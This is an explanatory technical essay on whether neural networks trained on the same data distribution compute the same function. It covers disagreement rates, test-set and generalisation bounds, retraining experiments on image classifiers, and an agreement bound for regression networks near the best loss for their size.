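# Do neural networks trained on the same input distribution learn the same function, and what does generalisation theory guarantee?

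## What counts as learning the same function

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "cat" or a predicted temperature. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Repeating the training from another random starting point, or with other examples of the same kind, produces different weights. Whether it also produces a different function depends on what counts as the same function. Generalisation theory, the branch of statistics and computer science that relates performance on training examples to performance on new ones, gives only part of the answer, because most of its theorems concern the accuracy of a single model, and two accurate models can still differ.

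### Training loss, risk and independent runs

The standard set-up has a probability distribution over inputs and their correct answers. The input distribution is the part that covers inputs alone. Each training and test example is drawn independently from the full distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes this independence as the one assumption behind his results that nobody can verify. It often holds only roughly. In his example of forecasting rain from air pressure and cloud cover, independence is a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart.

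A loss function scores each prediction. For a classifier, which assigns labels, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For a model that predicts a number, the usual choice is the squared error. The chapter *Generalization*, from the 2024 notes for a course on the theory of neural networks, gives the standard definitions of three quantities based on the loss. The training loss of a function f, written R̂(f), is its average loss over the n training examples. The risk R(f) is its expected loss on a fresh example, which for a classifier is the probability of a wrong label. The excess risk is the risk minus the lowest risk attainable by any function, or by any function in a stated class. If the lowest error any function can achieve on a task is 20%, a classifier with 23% error has an excess risk of three percentage points.

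An independent run is one complete training with its own random seed and, in some experiments, its own sample of data. The seed usually fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) separated these sources of difference by training pairs of image classifiers that differed in only one of them. Some pairs differed in their initial weights, some in the order of their data, and some in the data itself, with the two networks trained on disjoint halves. This separation is useful because networks trained on different data have different evidence about the task, while any disagreement between networks that differ only in their initial weights comes from the training procedure.

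### Three grades of sameness

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 999, all equally likely, and the task is to label each one even or odd. Network A computes the answer from the last digit alone. Network B is in effect a table of the thousand correct answers, and it outputs "odd" for every larger number. Network C repeatedly subtracts two until 0 or 1 remains.

A and B give the same label on every input that the distribution can produce, which is called output agreement. For trained networks, "approximately equivalent" usually means output agreement with a small amount of disagreement allowed. A and B are still different functions, because A labels 1,000 even and B labels it odd. A and C are functionally equivalent, because they give the same output on every whole number, including those the distribution never produces. However, they use different internal computations to produce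 that output, so they do not share a mechanism.

The disagreement rate, which measures output agreement between two classifiers, is the probability that they give different labels to a fresh input. For models with numerical outputs, the measure is the mean squared disagreement, the expected value of (f₁(x) − f₂(x))² on a fresh input x. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) use mean squared disagreement in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* to study when models trained separately on samples from the same distribution agree on most inputs.

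Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey ways of comparing networks and sort them into functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare the activity of internal layers. If the outputs of two networks differ substantially, their internal activity must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs, however, can come from dissimilar internals. Klabunde and colleagues add that high agreement on one set of inputs does not establish agreement in general, because those inputs may have been easy and inputs from outside the distribution tend to amplify differences. The raw weights are a poor guide to either kind of similarity, since reordering the neurons of a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function or the mechanism.

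### From two error rates to a disagreement rate

Suppose that the task has two labels, and that two classifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂. They agree on an input when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since only one wrong label is available. Let e₁₂ be the probability that both err on the same input. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add up the two cases and find that the probability of agreement is 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂. It follows that

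disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

Suppose two classifiers each have 5% error. If they err on exactly the same inputs, e₁₂ is 5% and they never disagree. If they never err together, e₁₂ is zero and they disagree on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, e₁₂ is 0.25% and they disagree on 9.5% of inputs, close to the maximum. Equal accuracy therefore does very little to make two classifiers agree. To disagree on only 2% of inputs, these two would both have to be wrong on 4% of inputs, which is most of their mistakes.

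With more than two labels the equation fails, because two classifiers can both be wrong and still give different labels. The disagreement rate still cannot exceed e₁ + e₂, because at least one classifier is wrong wherever their labels differ. This is the triangle inequality, with the true labels as the third point. Klabunde and colleagues give the full range, from the difference between the two error rates up to their sum, capped at 100%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) states the limit for a competitor that is nearly as good as the best model. If the best model has error e and the competitor's is at most e + ε, they conflict on at most 2e + ε of the examples.

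Marx and colleagues also give a small example in which two models reach this limit. A dataset has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. The points at two opposite corners are positive and the rest are negative. A linear classifier, which divides the plane with one straight line, can get at most three corners right. Four linear classifiers do this, each misclassifying a different corner. Each has 25% error, and any two disagree on 50 points. Every point receives conflicting labels from at least one pair of these classifiers.

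That problem comes from the limits of straight lines, and a richer class of functions would remove it. Problems caused by noise in the labels are harder to remove. Suppose the label follows a clear rule on 60% of inputs and is a fair coin flip on the other 40%. A classifier that has learned the rule makes no errors on the 60% and is wrong half the time on the rest, so its risk is 20%. No function can do better, so every classifier of this kind has an excess risk of zero. Suppose one such classifier answers "positive" on all the coin-flip inputs and another answers "negative". Exactly one of them errs on each of those inputs, so e₁₂ is zero, and they disagree on 20% + 20% = 40% of all inputs. Because both are optimal, more data, better training or a larger network could not improve either, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. If each classifier instead picked a fixed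 answer at random for each coin-flip input, they would disagree on about half of those inputs, or 20% of the total.

On real data, models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about many individuals. Marx and colleagues studied a widely used dataset of criminal defendants, collected by the news organisation ProPublica, and looked for linear models that predict reoffending almost as well as the best one. A model only 1% less accurate than the best gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of the individuals, and the choice among such models affected the predictions for 44% of them. They searched for the model that conflicted most with the best one, so these figures show how much good models can disagree. Two ordinary training runs could disagree much less.

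*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) shows that no deterministic training method, meaning one whose result depends only on its training sample, can guarantee both near-optimal error and agreement between runs on every distribution. The theorem applies to any class of functions that can label some pair of inputs in all four possible ways. If a deterministic method comes within five percentage points of the lowest error in that class, with 99% probability, on every distribution, then there is some distribution on which two runs with fresh samples have at least a 1% chance of disagreeing on more than half of the inputs.

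The proof by Hopkins and colleagues again uses coin flips, with just two inputs, each labelled by its own biased coin. When a coin strongly favours one label, an accurate method must predict that label. As the biases vary, the method has to move between the four possible answers (both positive, both negative and the two mixed ones), and for each setting of the coins it gives at least one answer with reasonable probability. A topological argument shows that, for some setting, the method gives two opposite answers with a probability of at least 10% each. Two runs at that setting differ on both inputs at least 2% of the time. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often real datasets are close to such a setting.

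Numerical prediction under squared error leaves less room for disagreement, because each input has a unique best prediction, the average of the possible answers. If a model has to predict 1 for heads and 0 for tails, every optimal model must output 0.5 for a fair coin. Hopkins and colleagues make the same point about estimating a mean, where two estimates within α of the truth are within 2α of each other. Much of the disagreement between classifiers can therefore arise in the last step, when a number becomes a label. With a cutoff of 0.5, outputs of 0.501 and 0.499 get opposite labels even though they are almost equal.

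Two models that predict numbers must also nearly agree if both are almost perfectly accurate. For any correct answer y, (f₁ − f₂)² is at most 2(f₁ − y)² + 2(f₂ − y)², so if each model has a mean squared error of at most ε, their mean squared disagreement is at most 4ε. Eaton and colleagues point out that few tasks permit such accuracy, and they obtain more useful bounds on disagreement by comparing both models with the average of the two.

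### What a held-out test set guarantees

Nobody can compute risk exactly, since nobody knows the distribution. Engineers estimate it with a held-out test set, a collection of examples that played no part in training. For a fixed classifier, each test example is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the observed share of errors can stray from that probability. In the form that Langford gives, with m test examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

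|R(f) − test error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the right-hand side is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. Four times as many examples would halve it. The formula does not include the number of weights in the network or the training method.

The formula gives a looser bound than necessary when errors are rare. Langford lists a tighter one for that case. With it, an observed error of 5% on 10,000 examples puts the true rate below about 5.6% with 95% confidence. When no errors are observed, the bound is easy to derive. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in m draws is (1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−pm). Setting e^(−pm) equal to δ gives p = ln(1/δ)/m, which is 0.03% for 10,000 draws and 95% confidence.

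The same reasoning applies to disagreement between two networks if we treat the second network's label as the correct one, so that an "error" is an input on which they differ. The test then needs no correct labels, only fresh inputs, which are often easy to collect. Platanios and colleagues rely on this when they estimate agreement from unlabelled data, and so do Jiang and colleagues in their experiments with image classifiers. If two networks give the same label on all of 10,000 fresh inputs, their disagreement rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, and reaching this conclusion requires no theory of why they agree.

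The guarantee holds only if the engineer chooses the networks before looking at the test examples. Someone who tries many networks on one test set and keeps the best will tend to pick one that was lucky on those examples, so the margin for a single network no longer applies.

The guarantee is also limited when the condition holds, because risk and disagreement rate are averages over the input distribution and guarantee nothing about a single input. Two networks with a disagreement rate of 0.03% could be certain to disagree on 300 inputs in every million, and the rate does not identify which ones. Testing also mostly misses rare kinds of input. If a kind turns up once in a million draws, a test set of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing an example, and two networks could differ on every such input without any visible effect on the measured rate. The test gives no information about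 inputs that the distribution never produces, such as the number 1,000 in the parity example.

A person whose loan application depends on a classifier may care less about how often training runs agree on average than about whether they agree on that application. Hopkins and colleagues define pointwise replicability, which requires that, for each fixed input, two runs on fresh samples give the same label with high probability. Low average disagreement does not guarantee this. Two runs could disagree on only 1% of inputs on average and still have an even chance of disagreeing about one particular applicant, if training is equally likely to produce a "yes" or a "no" for that person.

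### The form of a generalisation bound

A held-out test measures a network after training. A generalisation bound uses the training examples themselves, and its general form is this: with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + B.

The risk of the trained model exceeds its training loss by at most B. The size of B depends on n, δ and a property of the learning problem, such as how many functions training could have chosen from. Hoeffding's inequality alone cannot give this result because it requires a function fixed in advance, and f is chosen using the same examples that R̂(f) averages over.

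The simplest bound covers a finite list of candidates. *Generalization* gives the example of 100 networks with random weights, from which someone picks the one that best fits the data without training any. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that each network's training loss is misleading, and adding up the 100 chances limits the probability that at least one is misleading. The result is B = √( (ln 100 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ). With n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, B is about 2.0 points, against 1.4 for a single network fixed beforehand. This B holds for all the functions on the list at once, a property called uniform convergence. Trained networks come from a vastly larger set, and finding a usefully small B for them is much harder.

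Whatever the value of B, a bound of this form covers the risk of one model, not the distance between two. Applying it to two runs and adding the results does, however, bound their disagreement. If both networks fit their training examples perfectly and B is three percentage points, each has a risk of at most 3%, and by the triangle inequality they disagree on at most 6% of fresh inputs, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. Because this method compares each network with the correct labels, how tight the bound can be depends on how predictable the labels are. In the coin-flip task no classifier has a risk below 20%, so even if both risks were known exactly, the upper bound on disagreement would be at least 40%. It would be the same for two identical networks as for two that give opposite answers on every coin-flip input.

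## Image classifiers retrained with a new random seed

The sum of two classifiers' risk bounds limits how much they can disagree, but their actual disagreement can be anywhere below that limit. Researchers can measure the actual disagreement by training the same network many times. Most of the experiments described here date from 2020 to 2023 and use residual networks (ResNets), a standard design for image recognition, in versions that are small by 2026 standards. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cat and ship, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

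### Sixty thousand runs of one recipe

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeatedly trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The seed also determined the random flips, shifts and blanked-out patches applied to the images. Jordan carried out 60,000 runs each at 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The standard deviation of test accuracy fell from 1.87 percentage points for untrained networks to 0.56 after 4 epochs, 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64.

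The 64-epoch networks had a mean accuracy of 94.42%. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and some seeds gave more than 95%. To test whether the high-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. The high-scoring runs happened to suit those particular test images and would have been no more accurate than the others on new ones.

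A simple model accounts for nearly all of the spread. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test image i, and suppose that within a run, an error on one image makes errors on other images neither more nor less likely. A run then resembles a toss of n differently biased coins, one for each test image, and the variance of its test error is

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the 64-epoch networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, slightly below the measured 0.149. If some runs were better than others overall, their errors would rise and fall together on many images, and the measured variance would exceed the prediction. Jordan proved that the excess variance, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of how much the risk itself varies between runs. This gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points for the risk, so its variance is about 20 times smaller than the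 variance on the test set. A further 1,000 runs of a larger ResNet on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gave 0.034 points at a mean accuracy of 71.0%.

This uniform quality depends on the training recipe. After only 4 epochs, the estimated standard deviation of the risk was still 0.52 points. Doubling the learning rate (the size of the training steps) from its best value increased the variance of the risk about fivefold. Jordan also fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT, 1,000 times each, to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the risk was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 points for the larger one, so some seeds produced much better models than others when the larger version was fine-tuned.

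### How many errors two runs share

Equally good runs can still misclassify different images. Jordan's 64-epoch networks classified CIFAR-10 test image 776 correctly in 36.2% of runs. If we pick two of these networks at random, the chance that exactly one is right about the image is 2 × 0.362 × 0.638, or 46%. The networks classified image 796 correctly in 60.7% of runs. If errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the observed share was 21.83%. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

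This independence holds between different images within a run. The errors of two runs are still related, because some images are hard for almost every run and most are easy for all of them. The 9.5% disagreement in the earlier example of two classifiers with 5% error was based on the assumption that their errors were unrelated.

Jordan's figures are enough to work out how many errors two runs share. A predicted standard deviation of 0.145 points on 10,000 images means that εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) averages about 2.1%. Two separate runs both err on image i with probability εᵢ², which averages the mean error minus 2.1%, or about 3.5%. An average run gets 558 test images wrong. A second run also gets about 350 of those wrong and makes about 210 errors of its own. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the runs would share only about 31.

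Exactly one of the two networks is therefore right on about 420 of the 10,000 test images, although their true accuracies typically differ by only about 0.05 percentage points, or 5 images in 10,000. A network retrained with a new seed repeats only about three-fifths of the first network's errors.

### Disagreement about as large as the error rate

With ten labels, two networks can also disagree when both are wrong, so the calculation above only narrows the disagreement rate of Jordan's networks to between 4.2% and 7.7%. Other experiments suggest that the disagreement rate is generally close to the error rate.

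In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of ResNets on disjoint subsets of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and varied the number of training examples. The probability that the two networks agreed on a test image was close to the test accuracy of one of them, even when that accuracy was low. They called this the agreement property, and it does not follow from accuracy alone. It also held approximately for kernel methods and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks, so it is not specific to neural networks.

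Nakkiran and Bansal regard the property as part of a broader pattern among interpolating classifiers, which fit every training example. In one experiment, they relabelled 30% of the cats as objects and trained a network to tell animals from objects until it fit all the labels, including the false ones. On new images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects but classified most other animals correctly, although no training label identified an animal as a cat. Its answers for cats looked more like random draws from the cats' training labels than the answers of an ideal classifier, which would have labelled every cat an animal.

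This suggests why agreement might match accuracy. If a network's answers follow the same distribution as the true labels, another network is as likely to match its answer as to match the true label. The classifiers in the previous section that picked a fixed random answer for each coin-flip input fit this description, since their error and disagreement rates were both 20%.

Jiang and colleagues found that two networks agree only slightly more often when they learn from the same examples than when they learn from different ones. The table gives their averages for ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

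| What differs between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

In the main experiments, test error was typically between 0.9 and 1.0 times the disagreement rate when the networks were trained on different data, and between 1.0 and 1.3 times when they were trained on the same data. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers. It held with some deviations on a CIFAR-10 training set cut to 2,000 images, where errors rose to 50% or more. Sharing the data thus removes only a modest part of the disagreement, and randomness in training is enough to produce the rest. Because test error is close to the disagreement rate, anyone who trains a network twice can estimate its error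 from unlabelled images.

### Why calibration makes disagreement equal error

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over pairs of runs, if the runs are collectively well calibrated. This means that the share of all possible runs that choose a label matches how often that label is correct. For example, of all the images that 80% of runs label "cat", 80% must be cats.

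Suppose that there are only two labels, cat and dog, and consider all the images that a share q of runs label "cat".

1. Two independent runs disagree on such an image if one answers "cat" and the other "dog". This can happen in two ways, with a total probability of 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, a fraction q of these images are cats. A run mislabels a cat with probability 1 − q, so cats contribute q(1 − q) to the error.
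3. The remaining fraction, 1 − q, are dogs. A run mislabels a dog with probability q, so dogs contribute another q(1 − q).
4. The expected error on these images is therefore 2q(1 − q), the same as the expected disagreement. Every image belongs to one such group, for some value of q, so averaging over the groups makes the two rates equal overall.

With more than two labels, the same argument applies to each label k. Let qₖ be the fraction of runs that predict k for a given input. Two runs disagree when the first predicts some label k and the second predicts another, so expected disagreement is the average of Σₖ qₖ(1 − qₖ) over inputs. Calibration means that among inputs with qₖ = q, a fraction q belong to class k. A run misclassifies each of these with probability 1 − q, so they contribute q(1 − q) to the expected error, the same as the term for k in the disagreement. Expected error therefore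 equals expected disagreement.

The equality does not hold for each image separately. In a group of images where 80% of runs answer "cat", two runs disagree with probability 32% on every image. The error rate is 20% on the cats and 80% on the dogs, and only the weighted average is 32%. Nakkiran and Bansal had already observed that the agreement property fails on individual images, which ruled out a simpler explanation that every image is either easy for all runs or so hard that each run guesses at random.

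Not every training method satisfies the calibration condition. A method that always returned the same imperfect classifier would have zero disagreement, whatever its error rate. Its shares would all be 0 or 1, and some would be wrong, so its ensemble would not be calibrated. The theorem does not explain why networks should be calibrated. It also concerns an average over many pairs of networks, and Jiang and colleagues note that it does not explain why a single pair usually gives a good estimate.

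Jordan used the same condition to explain why test scores vary. In a two-label task, the variance of a run's error on an image in the group above is q(1 − q), which is half the group's expected error. If all runs have nearly the same risk R, the variance of accuracy on n test images is then about R/(2n). Calibrated networks that make any errors must therefore score differently from run to run on a finite test set. Jordan tested the formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it fitted the measured spread with R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit.

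### Doubts about the calibration condition

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a shorter proof of the theorem and questioned how much it explains. Let pₖ(x) be the true probability that x has label k. The expected accuracy of a run is the average of Σₖ pₖqₖ, and the expected agreement between two runs is the average of Σₖ qₖ². Subtracting one from the other gives

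disagreement − error = average of Σₖ qₖ(x) (pₖ(x) − qₖ(x)).

The two rates are equal whenever this one average is zero, which can happen when positive and negative differences cancel. Calibration requires a match at every level of q, and Kirsch and Gal argue that this condition is so strong that the equality follows almost immediately.

Their more practical objection is that the method is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this but think calibration may be a safe assumption on data from the training distribution. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, even within the CIFAR-10 test set, and was worse overall on a related dataset drawn partly from ImageNet. The guarantee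 is therefore weakest for the images on which networks disagree most, where an estimate of error would be most useful.

In the same experiments, however, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relationship seems more robust than the theorem offered to explain it. Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest this, because their measured calibration error, which is an upper bound on the gap between disagreement and test error, was three to four times the actual gap.

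In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ways of predicting accuracy without labels on 29 datasets that differ from the training data. Their 1,444 models include many architectures, not just retrained copies of one network. For each dataset, they ranked the models by a score based on agreement and compared this with their ranking by true accuracy. The rank correlation exceeded 0.7, their threshold for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets. It reached 0.97 on photographs of objects from unusual angles, but was −0.64 on tissue images from different hospitals, where the score tended to rank more accurate models lower.

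Agreement can evidently be useful on data where models may not be calibrated. The benchmark did not measure calibration, though, and ranking models correctly is easier than estimating their error rates. Yu and colleagues also compared a ResNet with a larger vision transformer, a newer type of image model, and found that most prediction methods did worse on the transformer.

### One changed bit in the starting weights

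The disagreement between runs on the same data must come from some random element of training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested which one matters most. They used a 14-layer ResNet that reaches 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and trained it 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. The sources were the starting weights, the order of the data, the random alterations to the images, and tiny arithmetic differences in the software library that does the computations. Each source alone produced an average disagreement of between 10.5% and 10.7%, and varying all of them together produced 10.7%.

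If each source of randomness contributed its own share, combining them should have caused more disagreement than any single source. Summers and Dinneen concluded that training amplifies any small difference until it reaches a common level. To test this, they took two identical set-ups and changed a single weight in one of them by one bit, the smallest step the computer's number format allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. By the end of training they were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%. When they repeated the experiment with other weights, the final networks varied roughly as much as they did with any other source of randomness.

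The sensitivity persists beyond the start of training. Runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then received different random numbers varied in accuracy nearly as much as runs that differed from the start. Linear models, by contrast, stayed close to their original course throughout training after a one-bit change.

Jordan confirmed the main result with a nudge that was much larger than one bit but still small, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, against 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. In short trainings the nudge caused clearly less disagreement than a new seed, so small differences seem to need time to grow. One consequence is that fixing the seed reproduces a network only if every arithmetic operation is identical too. (Stability in the sense of learning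 theory concerns changes to the training data, which is a separate matter.)

### A shared order of learning

Although training magnifies tiny differences, runs still learn images in a similar order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet and recorded which images each copy classified correctly after every epoch. At every stage, there were some images that nearly all copies classified correctly, and nearly all copies misclassified most of the others. As training continued, images moved from the second group to the first. If the copies had learned independently, about half of them would have classified a typical image correctly when their accuracy was 50%.

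Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over all epochs, so images that the networks learn early score high. The scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another architecture, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much less accurate AlexNet. The ResNets first learned the images that AlexNet could classify and then learned harder ones. Networks trained on separate portions of a training set also learned to classify the images in a common test set in almost the same order.

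This shared order fits the overlap between Jordan's networks. An image is about as hard for one run as for another, so hard images account for many of the errors that two runs share. On moderately hard images, such as number 776, the outcome changes from run to run.

The order in which examples are learned depends on both the learning method and the data. Hacohen and colleagues found no common order when networks learned to separate two overlapping clouds of random points, or when they memorised photographs with shuffled labels. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with the networks' order. A theory of why retrained networks agree as much as they do would therefore have to take account of both the training method and the structure of natural images.

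### Images unlike the training data

Nearly all of these measurements concern photographs similar to those in the training set. The inputs to which a network gives a particular label form a decision region, and two networks that agree on almost all photographs can still draw the boundaries of these regions differently elsewhere. Among earlier comparisons of retrained networks, Jordan cites one of decision boundaries, by Somepalli and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*

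Hacohen and colleagues tested their 27 ImageNet networks on several kinds of unfamiliar image, including indoor scenes from another collection, computer-generated pictures and random noise. The networks always agreed with each other more than they would have if they had labelled the images at random, but agreement fell as the images became less like the training data.

Accuracy also becomes less reproducible. For Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet networks, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same classes. Jordan calculates that a set of 50 runs will on average contain two networks whose accuracies on sketches differ by more than one percentage point, even though their accuracies on photographs are almost the same.

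## Regression networks close to the best loss for their size

The calibration argument for image classifiers relates their disagreement to their error rate but does not show that either is small. Eaton and colleagues directly prove a limit on disagreement for regression, the prediction of numbers. It applies to any two networks whose loss is close to the lowest that a network of their size can reach. The two training runs need not share data, a network design or the random bits that replicability relies on.

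### The midpoint identity

Let MSE(f) be the mean squared error of f on fresh examples (its risk under squared loss), and let D be the mean squared disagreement between f₁ and f₂. The proof compares both models with their average, f̄(x) = (f₁(x) + f₂(x))/2.

1. On an example with correct answer y, the two errors are r₁ = f₁(x) − y and r₂ = f₂(x) − y. Subtracting one from the other cancels y, so f₁(x) − f₂(x) = r₁ − r₂.
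2. The error of the average is (r₁ + r₂)/2, and its square is (r₁ + r₂)²/4.
3. For any two numbers, (r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − (r₁ + r₂)².
4. Taking the expectation of both sides over fresh examples gives

D = 2( MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄) ).

Suppose the correct answer is 10 and the models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16. The average prediction, 11, has a squared error of 1. The formula gives 2(4 + 16 − 2 × 1) = 36, which is the square of the gap between 8 and 14.

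Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit the general form of this identity, for any number of models, to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. It is usually used to show that averaging helps, since the average of two models has an error D/4 below the mean of their separate errors. Eaton and colleagues instead use it to show that if averaging two models could not reduce the error by much, the models must be close to each other. The averaged model is needed only for the proof and does not have to be built.

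### Two models near the best possible prediction

Statisticians call the best prediction under squared error, the average answer for an input, the conditional mean. No function has a lower mean squared error, and this includes f̄. Replacing MSE(f̄) in the identity with the error of the conditional mean can therefore only increase the right-hand side, which gives

D ≤ 2( excess risk of f₁ + excess risk of f₂ ),

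where excess risk is relative to the best of all functions.

For the fair coin discussed earlier, the conditional mean, 0.5, has a mean squared error of 0.25. If two models each have an error of 0.26, each has an excess risk of 0.01, so D is at most 0.04. The earlier bound for nearly perfect models, which compares both models with the correct answers, would give only D ≤ 1.04, which is vacuous because D can't exceed 1 when outputs are between 0 and 1.

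This bound is of little use for a network too small for its task, because such a network can have a large excess risk however well it is trained, and the bound then allows a large disagreement. The theorem for networks avoids this problem by comparing each network with networks only twice its size.

### Doubling the network

A ReLU unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let L(n) be the lowest mean squared error that a ReLU network with at most n units can reach, however the units are connected.

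The average of two n-unit networks is usually too complicated for another n-unit network to compute, but a network with 2n units can always compute it. The larger network runs the two side by side on the same input and adds half of one's output to half of the other's. This last step is only a weighted sum, so it needs no extra unit.

It follows that MSE(f̄) is at least L(2n). If each network's error is at most L(n) + ε, the midpoint identity gives

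D ≤ 4( L(n) − L(2n) + ε ).

L(n) − L(2n) is how much the best loss falls when the size doubles, and ε is how far the networks' loss is above the best loss for their size. Eaton and colleagues prove the same bound for regression trees, which predict by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. For trees, the depth doubles, because attaching a copy of one tree to every end point of the other produces a tree that can compute their average.

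Suppose that doubling the network size would reduce the best loss by 0.002 and that each network is within 0.001 of the best loss for its size. Then D is at most 4 × 0.003 = 0.012. If the outputs differed by more than 0.5 on a share p of inputs, those inputs alone would contribute more than 0.25p to D, so p is at most 0.012/0.25, or 4.8%. For differences above 0.2, the limit is 30%. For differences above 0.1, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem does not rule out a difference that large on every input.

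### How the bound changes with size

In many experiments, the loss of neural networks falls with size roughly as a power law, L(n) ≈ L* + c·n^(−γ), where L* is the loss that no increase in size can remove. Under this law, the gain from doubling is

L(n) − L(2n) ≈ c(1 − 2^(−γ))·n^(−γ),

which shrinks towards zero as n grows, even if L* is large. Eaton and colleagues give a typical range of 0.05 to 0.5 for γ in large networks. The range matters a great deal. Halving the gain takes four times as many units when γ is 0.5, and about a million times as many when γ is 0.05.

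Without a power law, much less is certain. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, it can fall by more than α in at most 1/α doublings of the network's size, so at some size up to 2^(1/α) units, doubling lowers the loss by no more than α. For α = 0.1, this happens at some size up to 1,024 units, and D is then at most 0.4 + 4ε. For α = 0.002, the figure in the example above, the limit is 2^500 units, which is more than any computer could hold.

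Eaton and colleagues also argue that developers would usually build a moderately larger model if it were much better, so the models in use should be at sizes where the loss curve is flat, and should therefore agree with each other. They suggest that this may help to explain the high agreement among large language models. The argument is weaker when cost or memory limits a model's size before the gains from a larger model run out.

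### Agreement without accuracy

The theorem requires a flat learning curve near size n. The loss itself can be high. Eaton and colleagues illustrate this with stacking, a method that trains k base models independently and then uses linear regression to find the best weighted sum of their outputs. If two people each stack their own k models, the expected disagreement satisfies

E[D] ≤ 4( S(k) − S(2k) ),

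where S(k) is the expected loss of a stack of k models. The proof pools all 2k base models. The average of the two stacks is a weighted sum of the pooled models, so it cannot beat the best such sum, and each person's models are in effect a random half of the pool.

In their example, nearly all base models are useless, but training very occasionally produces a perfect one, say once in a million runs. Suppose the useless models' outputs are uncorrelated with the correct answers. Regression then gives those models a weight of zero, so a stack without a perfect model predicts 0 for every input.

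With 100 base models each, the two stacks almost certainly both predict 0, so they agree almost perfectly although neither has learned anything. With 700,000 each, a stack has about an even chance of containing the perfect model. In about half of pairs, exactly one stack contains it, and the two then disagree as much as a perfect model and a useless one. With ten million each, both almost certainly contain it, and they agree again. The learning curve is flat at 100 and at ten million base models and steep at 700,000, as the bound requires.

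Jiang and colleagues estimated the error of image classifiers from their disagreement. The same method would give an estimated error close to zero for the 100-model stacks. It could also do so for two networks that are too small to learn a task and output nearly the same constant.

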